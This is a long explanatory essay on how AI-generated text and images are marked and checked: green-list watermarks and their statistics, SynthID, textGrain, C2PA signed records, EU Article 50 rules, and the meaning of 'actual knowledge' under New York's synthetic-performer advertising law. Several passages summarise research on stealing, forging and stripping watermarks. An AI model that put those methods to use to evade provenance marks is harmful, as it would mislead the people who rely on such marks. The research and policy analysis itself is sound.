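A detector infers a text's origin from its style, so its errors depend on who is writing and which models are popular. A watermark or a signed record avoids this problem because the maker of the AI system adds it on purpose and knows what to look for. The magazine editor would be better off with either one than with her detector's flag, but only if her freelancer's tool added one, it survived until the file reached her, and she had a way to read it.

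### Counting green words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues showed how to hide a pattern in those draws.

Before the model chooses each token, a random-number generator seeded with a secret key and the preceding token picks a fixed share of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as the "green list". The other tokens are red. The system adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then samples as usual. The green list changes with the preceding token. "River" may be green after "the" and red after "a", so a reader doesn't notice the watermark.

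A cruder version lets the model use only green tokens. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that this can spoil the text when few words fit, because the one right word may be red. If green tokens get a bonus instead, the model can still pick a red word when no green one fits. A larger bonus makes the watermark more robust but the prose worse.

To check a text, someone with the key rebuilds the green list for each position and counts how many tokens landed on theirs. If nobody marked the text, the count is a matter of luck. It follows a binomial distribution, according to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), like the number of heads from a weighted coin. For T tokens, a green share γ and a count of G green tokens, the test statistic is

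z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 200-token passage from the freelancer's article (about 150 words) would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1. A count of 80 would give a z-score of 30/6.1, or about 4.9. An unmarked passage would score that high about once in 450,000 times by the exact binomial calculation, so chance is an implausible explanation. The normal curve gives about once in two million because it understates the extreme tail here.

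Now suppose the freelancer edits the passage and 62 green tokens remain. Then z is about 2, and about 3 per cent of unmarked passages would score at least that high. If the editor tested one such passage from each of the 900 human articles she receives in a year, about 29 would score that high by chance. To bring the count from 80 to 62, the edits must have broken the link between token and list for three tokens in five. The freelancer could do this by changing fewer than three words in five, because changing a word also changes the list for the next word.

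A weak watermark can still be detected if the text is long enough. For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length. A text that is 40 per cent green scores 2.4 at 50 tokens, 4.9 at 200 and 9.8 at 800. The edited passage, at 31 per cent green, would score 4.8 if it were 1,200 tokens long.

### How this differs from a judgement of style

The false-positive rate of a watermark test can be calculated, whereas a detector's has to be measured on sample texts. The key picks the green lists at random, regardless of how anyone writes. A non-native speaker with a small vocabulary is therefore no more likely to use green words than a novelist is, so the test avoids the problem that the 2023 TOEFL study found in detectors. The calculation can be wrong if a text repeats itself a lot, because one chance match is then counted many times, but a careful test counts each repeated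 phrase only once. The test also keeps working when a new model is released, provided that the maker keeps the key and watermarks the new model's output too.

A watermark is evidence about system identity, and hence about AI use, but it reveals little about AI authorship. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people often use its Claude models to proofread, translate or summarise, so marked text may be based on someone else's words and ideas. Anthropic marks text at the level of the model, whatever the task, so a mark may appear on standard editing, which EU law exempts from its marking requirement.

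A light edit marks a text more strongly when the model chooses more of the words. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, notes that the signal grows as the tool rewrites more of the text. OpenAI says the mark may not be detectable when a model reproduces supplied text unchanged, because the model has hardly any freedom over the wording. The article by the freelancer who asked a chatbot for a smoother version of his 500 words would probably carry a watermark, though a style detector might well class it as human. That watermark would be close to decisive under a rule like Crikey's, which prohibits AI, but it would not settle the matter for Paul Gigot at the Wall Street Journal.

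### Text watermarks in use

Google's watermarking method, SynthID-Text, runs candidate tokens for each position through a kind of knockout tournament. The outcome depends on a secret key and the few tokens before it. Search Engine Journal reports that Google marks text from the Gemini app and website. Anthropic uses a version of the same method to mark text worldwide and has been adding it to its older models.

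OpenAI built its own method, called textGrain. For each token, the system makes several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, each favouring different tokens, which average out to the original. The secret key determines which version the model draws from. ChatGPT text carries this mark only in the EU, but business customers using OpenAI's programming interface can switch it on anywhere. If the freelancer wrote with ChatGPT in Ohio, the text would not carry OpenAI's mark, so the editor couldn't rule out ChatGPT by finding no mark.

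OpenAI has published test results for its text watermark, all at a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tool detected the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token psychology passages and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. Detection fell to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words changed. It was also substantially lower on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing. In a separate test using 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, detection ranged from 42.2 per cent in Romanian to 69.0 per cent in Spanish. OpenAI could raise the weaker figures by strengthening the watermark.

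These rates can go into the same formula as a detector's rates. Suppose one in ten of the articles the editor tests came from ChatGPT with watermarking switched on, and the tool wrongly finds a watermark in 1 per cent of the rest.

| Text tested | Marks found | Chance that a found mark is right | Chance that a text with no mark found came from marked ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens, unedited | 95% | 91% | 0.6% |
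| 200 tokens, unedited | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Romanian | 42.2% | 82% | 6% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 17% | 65% | 9% |

In the last row, finding no mark lowers the probability only from 10 per cent to 9. The last column also covers only ChatGPT with its mark on, so an article with no OpenAI mark may still have come from another system.

The found marks in this table are weaker evidence than people tend to assume a watermark provides. Their false-positive rate of 1 per cent is far worse than Pangram's on human abstracts, though OpenAI chose that rate for its tests and could choose a stricter one. In the green-list example, a 1 per cent cut-off would fall at about 66 green tokens, and the passage with 80 is much stronger evidence than one that just reaches the cut-off. An editor told only that a mark was found can't tell the two apart, so she should ask for the score, or at least the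 false-positive rate.

### Marks in pictures and sound

A picture has far more room for a hidden pattern than a paragraph. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system of the same name, which marks pictures after they are generated. An encoder makes changes too slight to see, and a matching decoder looks for them. OpenAI puts SynthID marks in the pictures and audio that ChatGPT generates.

Google's developers say that the mark survives common changes such as cropping and compression. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a literature review, cites work that found even basic alterations weaken it. According to OpenAI's guidance, the marks can withstand light edits and may withstand screenshots, but heavy cropping, compression and format conversion can make them undetectable. For audio, clips of 10 to 60 seconds give the best results.

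*MarkNull* (2026) tested several methods of deliberately removing a watermark on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3, then used Google's Gemini chatbot to check whether the SynthID mark was still there. The mark withstood one method but failed badly against the stronger ones. Twenty pictures are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even twenty removals in twenty attempts would be compatible with a true rate of 86 per cent. The test also doesn't measure ordinary wear, such as how often a marked picture survives being sent through a messaging app, which the editor needs to know about her photograph. The only evidence on re-recording is EBU Spotlight's one case of a picture photographed on a screen.

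So if the editor's checker finds a SynthID mark in the photograph, she has good reason to think that an AI tool processed it, but she may need to know more than that. In June 2026, OpenAI told people who found one of its signals in an image that its tools had generated the image. By November, OpenAI said on its help page only that one of its tools had probably processed the file, and that the signal did not show whether or how much the tool had generated or edited it. The newer wording is better because a genuine photograph retouched with an AI tool can carry the same mark as an image that an AI generated.

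### Signed records

The dominant standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the notes it attaches to files are called Content Credentials. Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers use the standard, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The note can record which tool made or changed a file, and when. The software computes a short fingerprint of the content, adds it to the note and signs the whole note with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate. If someone alters the content afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. A valid signature practically never arises by accident, so checking one doesn't require estimating probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, any C2PA-aware program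 can read the note.

The signed note can be separated from the picture. OpenAI warns that a screenshot or file conversion can lose it, and that platforms and editing tools may remove it. OpenAI uses both signed notes and watermarks on images because a note can carry more detail and a watermark is more likely to last. The missing record on the freelancer's photograph is therefore little evidence of whether AI made it.

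A signed record can support the claim that a picture came from a camera, which an AI watermark cannot do. If the freelancer sends the original file with a valid signature from a camera maker, the editor has better evidence for the photograph than any number of searches that find no AI mark. The signature proves which device signed the file, but not that the scene in front of the lens was what the caption says.

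### Forged marks

Everything so far assumes that a mark gets into a text or picture only when the marked system handled it. Spoofing breaks that assumption by making content carry the mark of a generator that did not produce it. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed that an outsider who spends less than $50 on queries to a marked model can learn enough about its pattern to forge the mark or strip it out, with an average success rate above 80 per cent. They attacked published schemes of the green-list family, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to SynthID-Text or textGrain. Vechev is now one of the outside researchers helping OpenAI to study textGrain.

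A watermark is weaker evidence of AI origin when someone may have forged it. Suppose the test has a false-positive rate of one in 450,000, but one human text in 200 carries a planted mark. The effective false-positive rate is then about one in 200, and the mark loses nearly all of its statistical strength. Its value as evidence therefore depends on whether anyone had a motive to plant it. Hardly anyone would bother to plant a mark in a freelance article about gardening, but a rival might plant one in a columnist's leaked draft, and a politician's staff would have reason to add one to a genuine but embarrassing photograph.

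Signed records are harder to forge than watermarks, because a forger needs a private key or has to get a legitimate tool to sign something misleading. But even without forgery, an AI tool can accurately mark a real photograph that it has only sharpened, and someone can then use the mark to discredit the photograph.

A study that the European Commission published in May 2026 treats how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of a marking technique's reliability. But the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) describes a different reliability test in the EU's final Code of Practice, which covers how accurately a tool finds marks in unaltered content and how that accuracy varies with length, size, diversity and meaning. Neither part measures how easily a mark can be forged, though the value of finding a mark largely depends on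 this.

### Whether any mark can be permanent

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the content noticeably worse. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), they proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

The proof that an attacker can remove a watermark makes two assumptions. First, the attacker can tell whether an altered text is still a good answer to the original request. Second, the attacker can make small random changes that preserve the quality often enough, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other. After enough changes, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers. Very few of those carry the mark, because otherwise the test would often flag unmarked text. The proof holds for any watermarking scheme, and the attacker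 doesn't need the key.

How widely the theorem applies depends on its assumptions. The first becomes easier to meet as models improve, since judging an essay is usually easier than writing one. The second is plausible for an essay, which can be written well in many ways, and doubtful for a short factual answer. But such an answer also leaves little room for a watermark, because both adding and removing one depend on freedom in wording.

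Proofs that some watermarks can't be removed without ruining the text assume that the attacker couldn't produce good text without the watermarked model. This is hard to believe because anyone can download a strong model, and a person who has one doesn't need to remove a watermark.

The theorem is about a determined attacker, so it is no evidence that ordinary copying or compression destroys marks. It also concerns only erasure. It makes the absence of a mark less informative and leaves the value of a found mark where it was. (Someone who strips a mark on purpose may also be trying to avoid knowledge, which raises questions of willful blindness.)

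### What the EU requires makers to do

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land (2026).

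The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duty binds companies that don't sign as well. Orrick's summary of its marking and detection measures comes to this:

| Content | Marks | Who can use the detection tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, audio and video that may circulate online | Signed metadata and a watermark | Anyone, normally free |
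| Text inside a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata and a watermark | Anyone, normally free |
| Free-form text of 200 tokens or more | Watermark only | Access may be limited to verified experts |
| Text under 200 tokens | None | Nobody, since there is no mark |

The Code requires two layers because no single technique is good enough. It doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says that no other technology fits its description of signed metadata. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer on a web page, gets only a watermark because it has no file to hold metadata. The square-root rule makes some length threshold necessary. The Code's threshold of 200 tokens reflects what current techniques can do "with at least a basic level of reliability", as PPC Land puts it, and should fall as they improve.

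Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users of their detection tools a reasonable fee. A tool must make clear which kind of evidence its answer relies on, such as metadata or a watermark. The provider must delete the uploaded content immediately after the check. This protects the freelancer's unpublished work, but it could leave the editor with no proof that she checked. The Code therefore allows a tool to export the result with a digital signature and a timestamp, according to the law firm PLMJ. A provider may retire a tool only if it offers a replacement that is at least as capable and can still read the old marks.

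The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems put on the market from that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Content from before 2 August needs no mark, so searches for marks will miss a great deal of AI material for years to come. By 2 February 2027, companies that signed the Code must make their watermark detection work across systems. They can do this through a public standard for access, a readable signpost in the content that indicates which tool to use, or a detection service run by a consortium.

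Such rules are harder to apply to openly downloadable models, because whoever runs the model controls how it draws tokens and can leave out the watermarking step. During the drafting, WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that works on video evidence, named requirements for open-weight models as one of four areas where the Code needed strengthening. Deployers have a separate duty to put a visible label on some published content.

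### Who is able to check

The editor can now check her photograph with free public tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, which look for their signals in an uploaded file, and with Gemini, which can look for Google's mark. Each tool covers only certain signals, so she has to try them all. OpenAI states that a "not detected" result doesn't rule out another company's model, or even one of OpenAI's own, since the metadata may be gone or the watermark too damaged to read. Even if every tool finds nothing, she learns little about a picture that has passed through a messaging app.

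She can't check the article herself. ArentFox Schiff stresses that only the company holding the secret key can run the test, and no one else can confirm the result. The Code lists the media, fact-checkers, researchers and law enforcement among the experts who should get access. Anthropic accepts applications from all of these groups, so the magazine could apply. OpenAI currently limits its text detector to research, academic and similar institutions that study how well such tools work, which excludes the magazine. It has kept the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives.

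Restricting access is a reasonable response to an unreliable test. A public text detector that is right 65 per cent of the time on edited articles would lead to many confident but mistaken accusations. Public access would also help forgers, who could keep adjusting a text until the tool reported a mark. But the restriction means that the freelancer, who has the most to lose from a mistaken finding, can't run the test on his own work or ask an independent expert to repeat it. A friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat also learns nothing from the mark. Brittney Ball, a technical writer, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency" in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026).

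Outsiders can't even reliably tell whether a given model carries a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test for the statistical traces of a watermark to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it marks, using only prompts and responses. The test found no mark in any of ten set-ups, although it worked on a small model that Desyatirikov had marked himself. He traced one possible cause on that small model. A marking system may skip any run of words it has seen before. If it counts the prompt as seen, it leaves out the mark exactly where the test looks for it.

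A redesigned test did find a shift of 0.57 in Fable's word choices, on a scale where two Claude models without a mark scored 0.07 and 0.12. But Desyatirikov recorded the result as inconclusive because Fable had refused 44 per cent of the requests and the refusals were unevenly spread, which broke a condition he had set in advance. When Anthropic later marked the two other models, one of them showed a shift of the same size, which suggests that the watermark was the cause. However, in another of his experiments, a different company's model with no watermark showed a shift of 0.59. For now, people outside Anthropic have to rely on the company to say which of its models carry a mark.

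If shared detection arrives in 2027, checking articles against more marks will produce more false positives. If ten companies' marks each have a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a check against all ten will find at least one mark in almost 10 per cent of unmarked articles, or about 86 of the magazine's 900 human-written articles a year. To keep the overall rate at 1 per cent, a shared service would have to lower the rate for each mark to about one in a thousand. It would then miss more of the short and edited texts that are already the hardest to detect.

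## Actual knowledge and whether a probability can amount to it

Detectors, watermark tools and signed records can make someone more or less confident that something came from an AI, but many rules apply only if the person knows it. The question of how much confidence amounts to knowledge matters most under actual knowledge, the strictest standard, which New York uses in its advertising law.

### New York's condition and California's lack of one

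The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires anyone who deals in property or services, and who produces or creates an advertisement for them, to conspicuously disclose that a synthetic performer is in it, "where such person has actual knowledge". The Act doesn't define actual knowledge or specify what the person must know. The natural reading is that they must know a synthetic performer is in the advertisement, whether or not they have heard of the law.

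A synthetic performer can be made without AI. The definition covers a figure created, reproduced or modified by computer, with generative AI or "a software algorithm", to look like a human performer but not recognisably like any real one. An advertiser who knows that the woman in the picture doesn't exist knows enough, even without knowing whether an AI or an animator made her. A harder case is a real model whom software has altered until nobody could recognise her. The word "modified" may bring her in, but Neumann (2026), in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, warns that several provisions remain open to interpretation, so an advertiser could know everything the retoucher did and still not know whether the law covers it.

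Audio advertisements are exempt, and so are those in which AI only translates a human performer's words. An advertisement for a film, game or other expressive work needs no label if it uses the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the total is hard to predict because, as Croke Fairchild points out, the Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. The Act also doesn't name an enforcer or expressly give private people a right to sue. The firm expects the state's Attorney General to enforce it.

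Under this standard, neither negligence nor recklessness is enough for a penalty.

California's SB 1050, which the governor signed in September 2026, makes it unlawful to create an advertisement that prominently includes a synthetic performer, and have it published, without a clear and conspicuous disclosure, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1050* (2026). By contrast with the laws discussed above, the summary contains no knowledge condition. Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, explain that "prominently" means that the figure demonstrates or illustrates the product in the foreground, narrates, or delivers the commercial message. Violations can lead to claims under the state's false-advertising and unfair-competition laws.

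TechNet (2026), a technology-industry group, wanted the duty to apply only where the figure was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material claim. It also asked for an exemption for audio advertisements like New York's. The signed law covers voiceovers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

California also treats newspapers, broadcasters and other advertising media differently from New York, which exempts them entirely. In California, a medium must stop carrying an advertisement once a court has ruled against the advertisement or its creator and the medium has been served with the order. This duty depends on whether the medium received the order, which is much easier to prove than what its advertising department believed about a picture.

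### Three advertisers with the same picture

Suppose three shoe shops each run an advertisement with the same artificial woman, and each produced the advertisement itself.

One owner ordered the woman in his advertisement from an avatar service, choosing her hair, age and accent from menus. He has actual knowledge that she is AI-generated, without relying on a detector or watermark, so in New York he must label the advertisement.

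Another owner got the picture from a design agency, which told him by email that the woman was AI-generated. If he read the email and believed it, he has actual knowledge too, on the agency's word. If he never opened it, he probably doesn't. In *Intel v. Sulyma*, the US Supreme Court held that under federal pension law people don't necessarily have actual knowledge of what is in documents they received but didn't read. New York's courts needn't interpret their own statute in the same way, but the reasoning rests on the ordinary meaning of the words. The owner would still have to overcome the obvious inference that people read their email. (If only his bookkeeper opened it, the question becomes whose knowledge counts as the shop's.)

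The last owner noticed that the woman's earrings don't match and that her shadow falls the wrong way. He correctly suspects that she is artificial, but suspicion is not actual knowledge, so he has no obligation in New York.

In California all three would have to label the advertisement if the woman demonstrates the shoes in the foreground. Jablon and Malouf advise advertisers to keep a searchable inventory of their digital assets and to get assurances about synthetic content from suppliers. In California these precautions only help, but in New York a supplier's frank answer can trigger the duty to label.

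### Long odds and the lottery ticket

Suppose the suspicious owner picked the picture at random from a stock library that truthfully states that 999 of its 1,000 faces are computer-made and one belongs to a real model. The chance that the face is synthetic is 99.9 per cent. Yet it would be odd to say he knows it is synthetic, since for all he can tell he picked the real model.

The library might instead caption each picture, with one in a thousand of its "computer-made" captions being wrong. If the owner reads that caption under his picture, most people would say he now knows it is computer-made, although his chance of being wrong is the same.

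Philosophers discuss this contrast as a puzzle about lotteries. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a woman who holds a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The draw is over, but she hasn't heard the result. She can be extremely confident that she lost, but she doesn't know it. If her ticket had a one-in-a-thousand chance and she read in the newspaper that other numbers had won, she would know she had lost, even if misprints were common enough to leave the same one-in-a-million chance that she had won. Thomson (1986) argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* that someone who has only the odds to go on doesn't know the result, however long the odds are.

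The puzzle is that the following claims are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. Evidence can give someone knowledge while leaving a small chance of error.
2. Whether evidence gives knowledge depends only on how probable it makes the fact.
3. Odds alone never give knowledge.

If knowledge allows a small chance of error, and only probability matters, then a high enough probability must amount to knowledge. Requiring certainty avoids this conclusion, but then nobody learns anything from a newspaper, an email or a caption, and New York's law would bind almost no one. Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to say that the owner with the random face knows. Thomson, like Enoch and colleagues, rejects the idea that only probability matters, and so has to explain what else knowledge requires.

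Courts face a similar puzzle. Suppose a thousand people attend a stadium event and only ten bought tickets. A court knows nothing about John except that he was there. The chance that he gatecrashed is 99 per cent. Convicting him on that basis seems wrong, even though convicting him on video evidence with the same chance of error seems fine.

The best-known real example is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). At about one in the morning, a bus on the main street of Winthrop forced a driver into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable had buses running at about that hour. The court ruled that the case shouldn't go to a jury, because a private or chartered bus could have been there. The tribunal needed an "actual belief" in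 the truth of the driver's claim, derived from the evidence, and it wasn't enough that the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her.

Nobody in the Rapid Transit case calculated the company's share of the traffic, so the case is less clear-cut than the versions philosophers have based on it, in which one company owns 70 or 90 per cent of the buses. Thomson points out that the evidence was not statistical at all.

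Under New York's law, the puzzle affects both whether the shop owner knew and whether a court may find that he knew. "Knowledge" in a statute may not mean what philosophers mean by it. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, which Enoch co-wrote, leaves the question open but notes his earlier argument that at least some legal uses of such words differ. The philosophical accounts are still useful here because the Act doesn't define the term.

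### A causal link to the case

Thomson's explanation is that people want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. In her example, a taxi weaves across the road and causes an accident, and six in ten of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That proportion has no such connection to which taxi was on the road. But if a witness says that the taxi looked red to him, its being red would explain why he says so. The evidence can also be something that helped cause the disputed fact. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, this would help explain why one of its taxis caused the accident.

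Thomson calls such evidence individualized. It can be weak, and it can be numerical. For example, if an employer's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, that statistic is evidence against the employer in a job applicant's discrimination case, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the refusal to hire the applicant. Individualized evidence matters to Thomson because a court that relies on it and is right isn't merely lucky.

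A lying witness is a problem for this account, as Martin Smith argues in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* If she never saw the taxi's colour, nothing about the taxi caused her testimony, yet a court with no reason to doubt her may rely on it. Thomson has a partial answer, since she requires a jury only to be sufficiently sure that the connection exists, which in a civil case means believing that it more probably exists than not.

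### Beliefs that track the truth

Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the woman's ticket had won, the newspaper would most probably have printed her numbers, and she would have stopped believing that she had lost. Without the newspaper, she would have kept believing it. The shop owner who picked a random face is like the woman without the newspaper. If he had happened to pick the real model, he would have been just as confident that the face was computer-made, because the library would still have contained 999 computer-made faces.

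Smith gives two kinds of counterexample. A witness with a grudge against the Blue Bus company might truthfully report that one of its vehicles caused an accident, but have been ready to lie if it hadn't. Her testimony isn't sensitive, yet a court may properly rely on it. Conversely, suppose that 99 of the 100 people who carried televisions out of a looted shop stole them, including Joe. He took his on impulse and would otherwise have left with nothing, so the evidence against him is sensitive. Convicting him on the 99 per cent figure is still wrong. Smith's deeper complaint is that a court can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive until it has decided whether Joe is guilty.

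Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They imagine parents choosing a legal system for their children. One system convicts only when its courts know the accused is guilty. The other doesn't require knowledge but convicts fewer innocent people. They think it would be perverse to choose the first. In their view, courts should distrust bare statistics because of the incentives that convicting on them would create. If 98 per cent of the crowd are gatecrashers and that is enough to convict John, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. Similarly, if a magazine rejected every product review because 98 per cent of those it receives are AI-made, a reviewer would have no reason to do the work himself.

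This argument is about how courts should establish facts, so it doesn't directly apply when a legislature has made knowledge a requirement of the rule, as New York's has.

### Errors that need an explanation

Smith proposes a third test, which he calls "normic support". Evidence gives a conclusion normic support if the conclusion's being false, given that evidence, would require more explanation than its being true. If the newspaper prints the wrong lottery numbers, something must have gone wrong, such as a typing error. If a ticket wins against odds of a million to one, nothing has gone wrong, since some ticket had to win. Similarly, an eyewitness's mistake needs an explanation, such as bad light, a hallucination or a lie, but the statistical case against John could be mistaken simply because he is one of the ten who paid.

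Smith treats normic support as necessary but not sufficient, and leaves room for a separate requirement of high probability. He has good reason to do so. Many things can interfere with an eyewitness's memory, so testimony may be fairly unreliable even though each mistake would have its own explanation. Enoch and colleagues object that the idea of "calling for an explanation" is itself unclear.

### Style scores, watermarks, signatures and confessions

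None of these philosophers was writing about AI detection, but their accounts can help sort the evidence an editor or advertiser might have.

| Evidence | Would AI origin help cause it? | Would it probably be absent if a person had made the item? | Would an error need a special explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of AI-made items in the pile | No | No | No |
| A style detector's flag | Yes, through the wording | Yes for most writers, no for some | Often not |
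| A watermark | Yes, through the secret key | Yes, unless someone planted it | Only if the match is too strong for chance |
| A valid signed record naming a generator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A confession | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Only the top row of the table resembles the lottery. A detector analyzes the particular article, and if a chatbot wrote it, the chatbot's word choices help explain the flag. A style score is therefore case-specific evidence in Thomson's sense, like the testimony of a witness with imperfect eyesight.

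A flag can also be sensitive and still probably be wrong. Even the weakest detector in Epoch AI's test would most probably not have flagged an article that a person wrote, but if only one article in a hundred were AI-made, most of its flags would be false. Sensitivity therefore can't take the place of high probability.

Sensitivity also depends on who the writer is. A typical non-native speaker in the 2023 TOEFL study would probably have been flagged even without using AI. An editor can check this for her freelancer by running articles he published before ChatGPT through the same detector. If they all pass, a flag on his new article is stronger evidence than the detector's average error rate suggests.

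A watermark has a more specific cause, a difference that one of Thomson's examples illustrates. A witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and very tall man commit a murder. Only one man in ten million has all four features, and the defendant, Mullins, is one of them. But in a world of a billion men, a hundred would fit the description, so on this evidence alone the chance that he is the killer is 1 per cent. Thomson then changes the example so that the killer has a single eye in the middle of his forehead. This mutation is so rare that Mullins is almost certainly the only living man with it, so the evidence now points to him in particular.

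AI-like prose is weak evidence that an AI wrote something, because many people also write that way. A strong watermark is better evidence, since hardly anything except the marked model produces it, but it identifies only the system. It may establish much less than New York's law requires an advertiser to know, because a mark in a picture can come from software that merely retouched a photo of a human model.

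Smith's test gives a less expected result. When a style detector wrongly flags an article, the cause may be ordinary, such as a plain style, and the software's designers expected a few such cases when they set the threshold. A watermark test can be wrong purely by luck, because an unmarked text can happen to contain many "green" words. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, such an error is like a lottery result. At one in 450,000, chance is still possible, but most people would look for another cause, such as a forged mark. Smith can't justify this reaction by rarity alone, since he insists that being normal is different from being frequent.

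A company's logo is a better model for signed records. Smith discusses *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.*, a 1980 Michigan case about a yellow truck with a Hertz logo that caused damage. Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks, and the court held it liable. Smith disagrees with some writers who treat this as a verdict on bare statistics, because a Hertz logo on somebody else's truck would need explaining. Likewise, if a valid signature naming an image generator is misleading, somebody stole a key or tricked a tool into signing the file.

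A false confession may have an ordinary explanation. A freelancer who admits that he "used AI" may mean a spelling checker, and one who fears losing the commission may admit to whatever the editor suggests. A confession is valuable mainly because the writer knows what he did, so it helps to ask him exactly what that was.

### The objection that everything rests on error rates

One could reply that watermarks and style scores are both tests with error rates, so neither is more specific to the individual case than the other. Many legal scholars make the same point about evidence in general, since even an eyewitness is right only a certain percentage of the time.

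Thomson accepts that error rates determine how much confidence to place in a causal link. If a witness often sees red where there is none, his report that the taxi was red deserves less weight. But a report with a known error rate still differs from a market share, which has no causal link to the taxi's colour and would have been the same whatever that colour was.

This answer puts watermarks and style scores on the same side of the line, so a watermark is no more case-specific than a score. Their error rates still differ in what they mean for one person, because a watermark's rate is the same for every writer, whereas a style detector's is an average over writers. An average of 1 per cent could mean that every writer runs a small risk of being wrongly flagged, or that one writer in a hundred is wrongly flagged every time, in which case the average understates the risk to that writer.

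### DNA matches

Courts convict people on DNA evidence, which comes with an explicit probability of a chance match, but most DNA evidence confirms a suspicion that already has other support. A better test of whether statistics alone can be enough is a "cold hit", where the police run a crime-scene sample through a database and it matches someone with no other known connection to the crime. Smith lists convictions in Tennessee, Ohio and California that rested on little or nothing more than the match, though other cold-hit cases ended in acquittals or reversals on appeal.

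Enoch and colleagues suggest that DNA evidence differs from the gatecrasher statistic because the police would probably not have found the defendant's DNA at the scene if he hadn't been the culprit. The evidence also doesn't weaken his incentive to obey the law, because someone planning a crime can hardly know in advance whether a sample will match him. Thomson's example of the one-eyed man suggests a similar answer, since a sufficiently rare trait identifies one person.

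Smith's standard would block convictions based on a cold hit alone, because an innocent person's profile can match by chance, with no contamination or tampering to explain it. He leaves open whether this is a reason to criticise the convictions or to abandon the standard.

I think the DNA cases count more heavily against Smith's standard than against the distinction itself. They undermine the view that evidence with a number attached can't be enough, but they don't support the claim that a court could convict John because of who else was in the stadium. A watermark is the closest counterpart to a DNA match, and the same caution about large searches applies. A watermark test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would almost certainly falsely match several of the magazine's 900 human-written articles. With a rate of one in 450,000, the chance of any false match would be about one in 500.

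### Whether 95 or 99.9 per cent is knowledge

Whether a probability amounts to knowledge depends on its source as well as its size. If 95 per cent of the faces in a library are synthetic, an advertiser who picks one at random doesn't know that his is, and he wouldn't know at 99.9 per cent either. A probability that comes from examining the picture itself can support knowledge, but 95 per cent is a weak basis. One in twenty advertisers who concluded from such a result that the face was synthetic would be wrong, so a careful person would say only that it probably is.

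The case for actual knowledge is much stronger at 99.9 per cent. Suppose a signed record shows that a generator made the whole figure, and the advertiser reads, understands and believes it. He seems to be in the same position as the owner who learned the truth from an email, since emails can be wrong too. It would be strange if an agency's word could give him actual knowledge and a more reliable record could not. If he only thinks the figure is very probably synthetic and doesn't make up his mind, the answer may depend on whether the law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, as the Model Penal Code does.

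Suppose an advertiser uses each face in the stock library once, in 1,000 unlabelled advertisements. He knows for certain that 999 of them contain a synthetic performer, but he doesn't know this of any particular one. New York's duty applies to the advertisement that contains the performer, so on a literal reading he may never have the required knowledge. A court could avoid this result by treating the whole campaign as one advertisement. The Act doesn't define a single violation, which leaves room for that argument, but the advertiser would then face one penalty instead of 999.

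### How much is at stake

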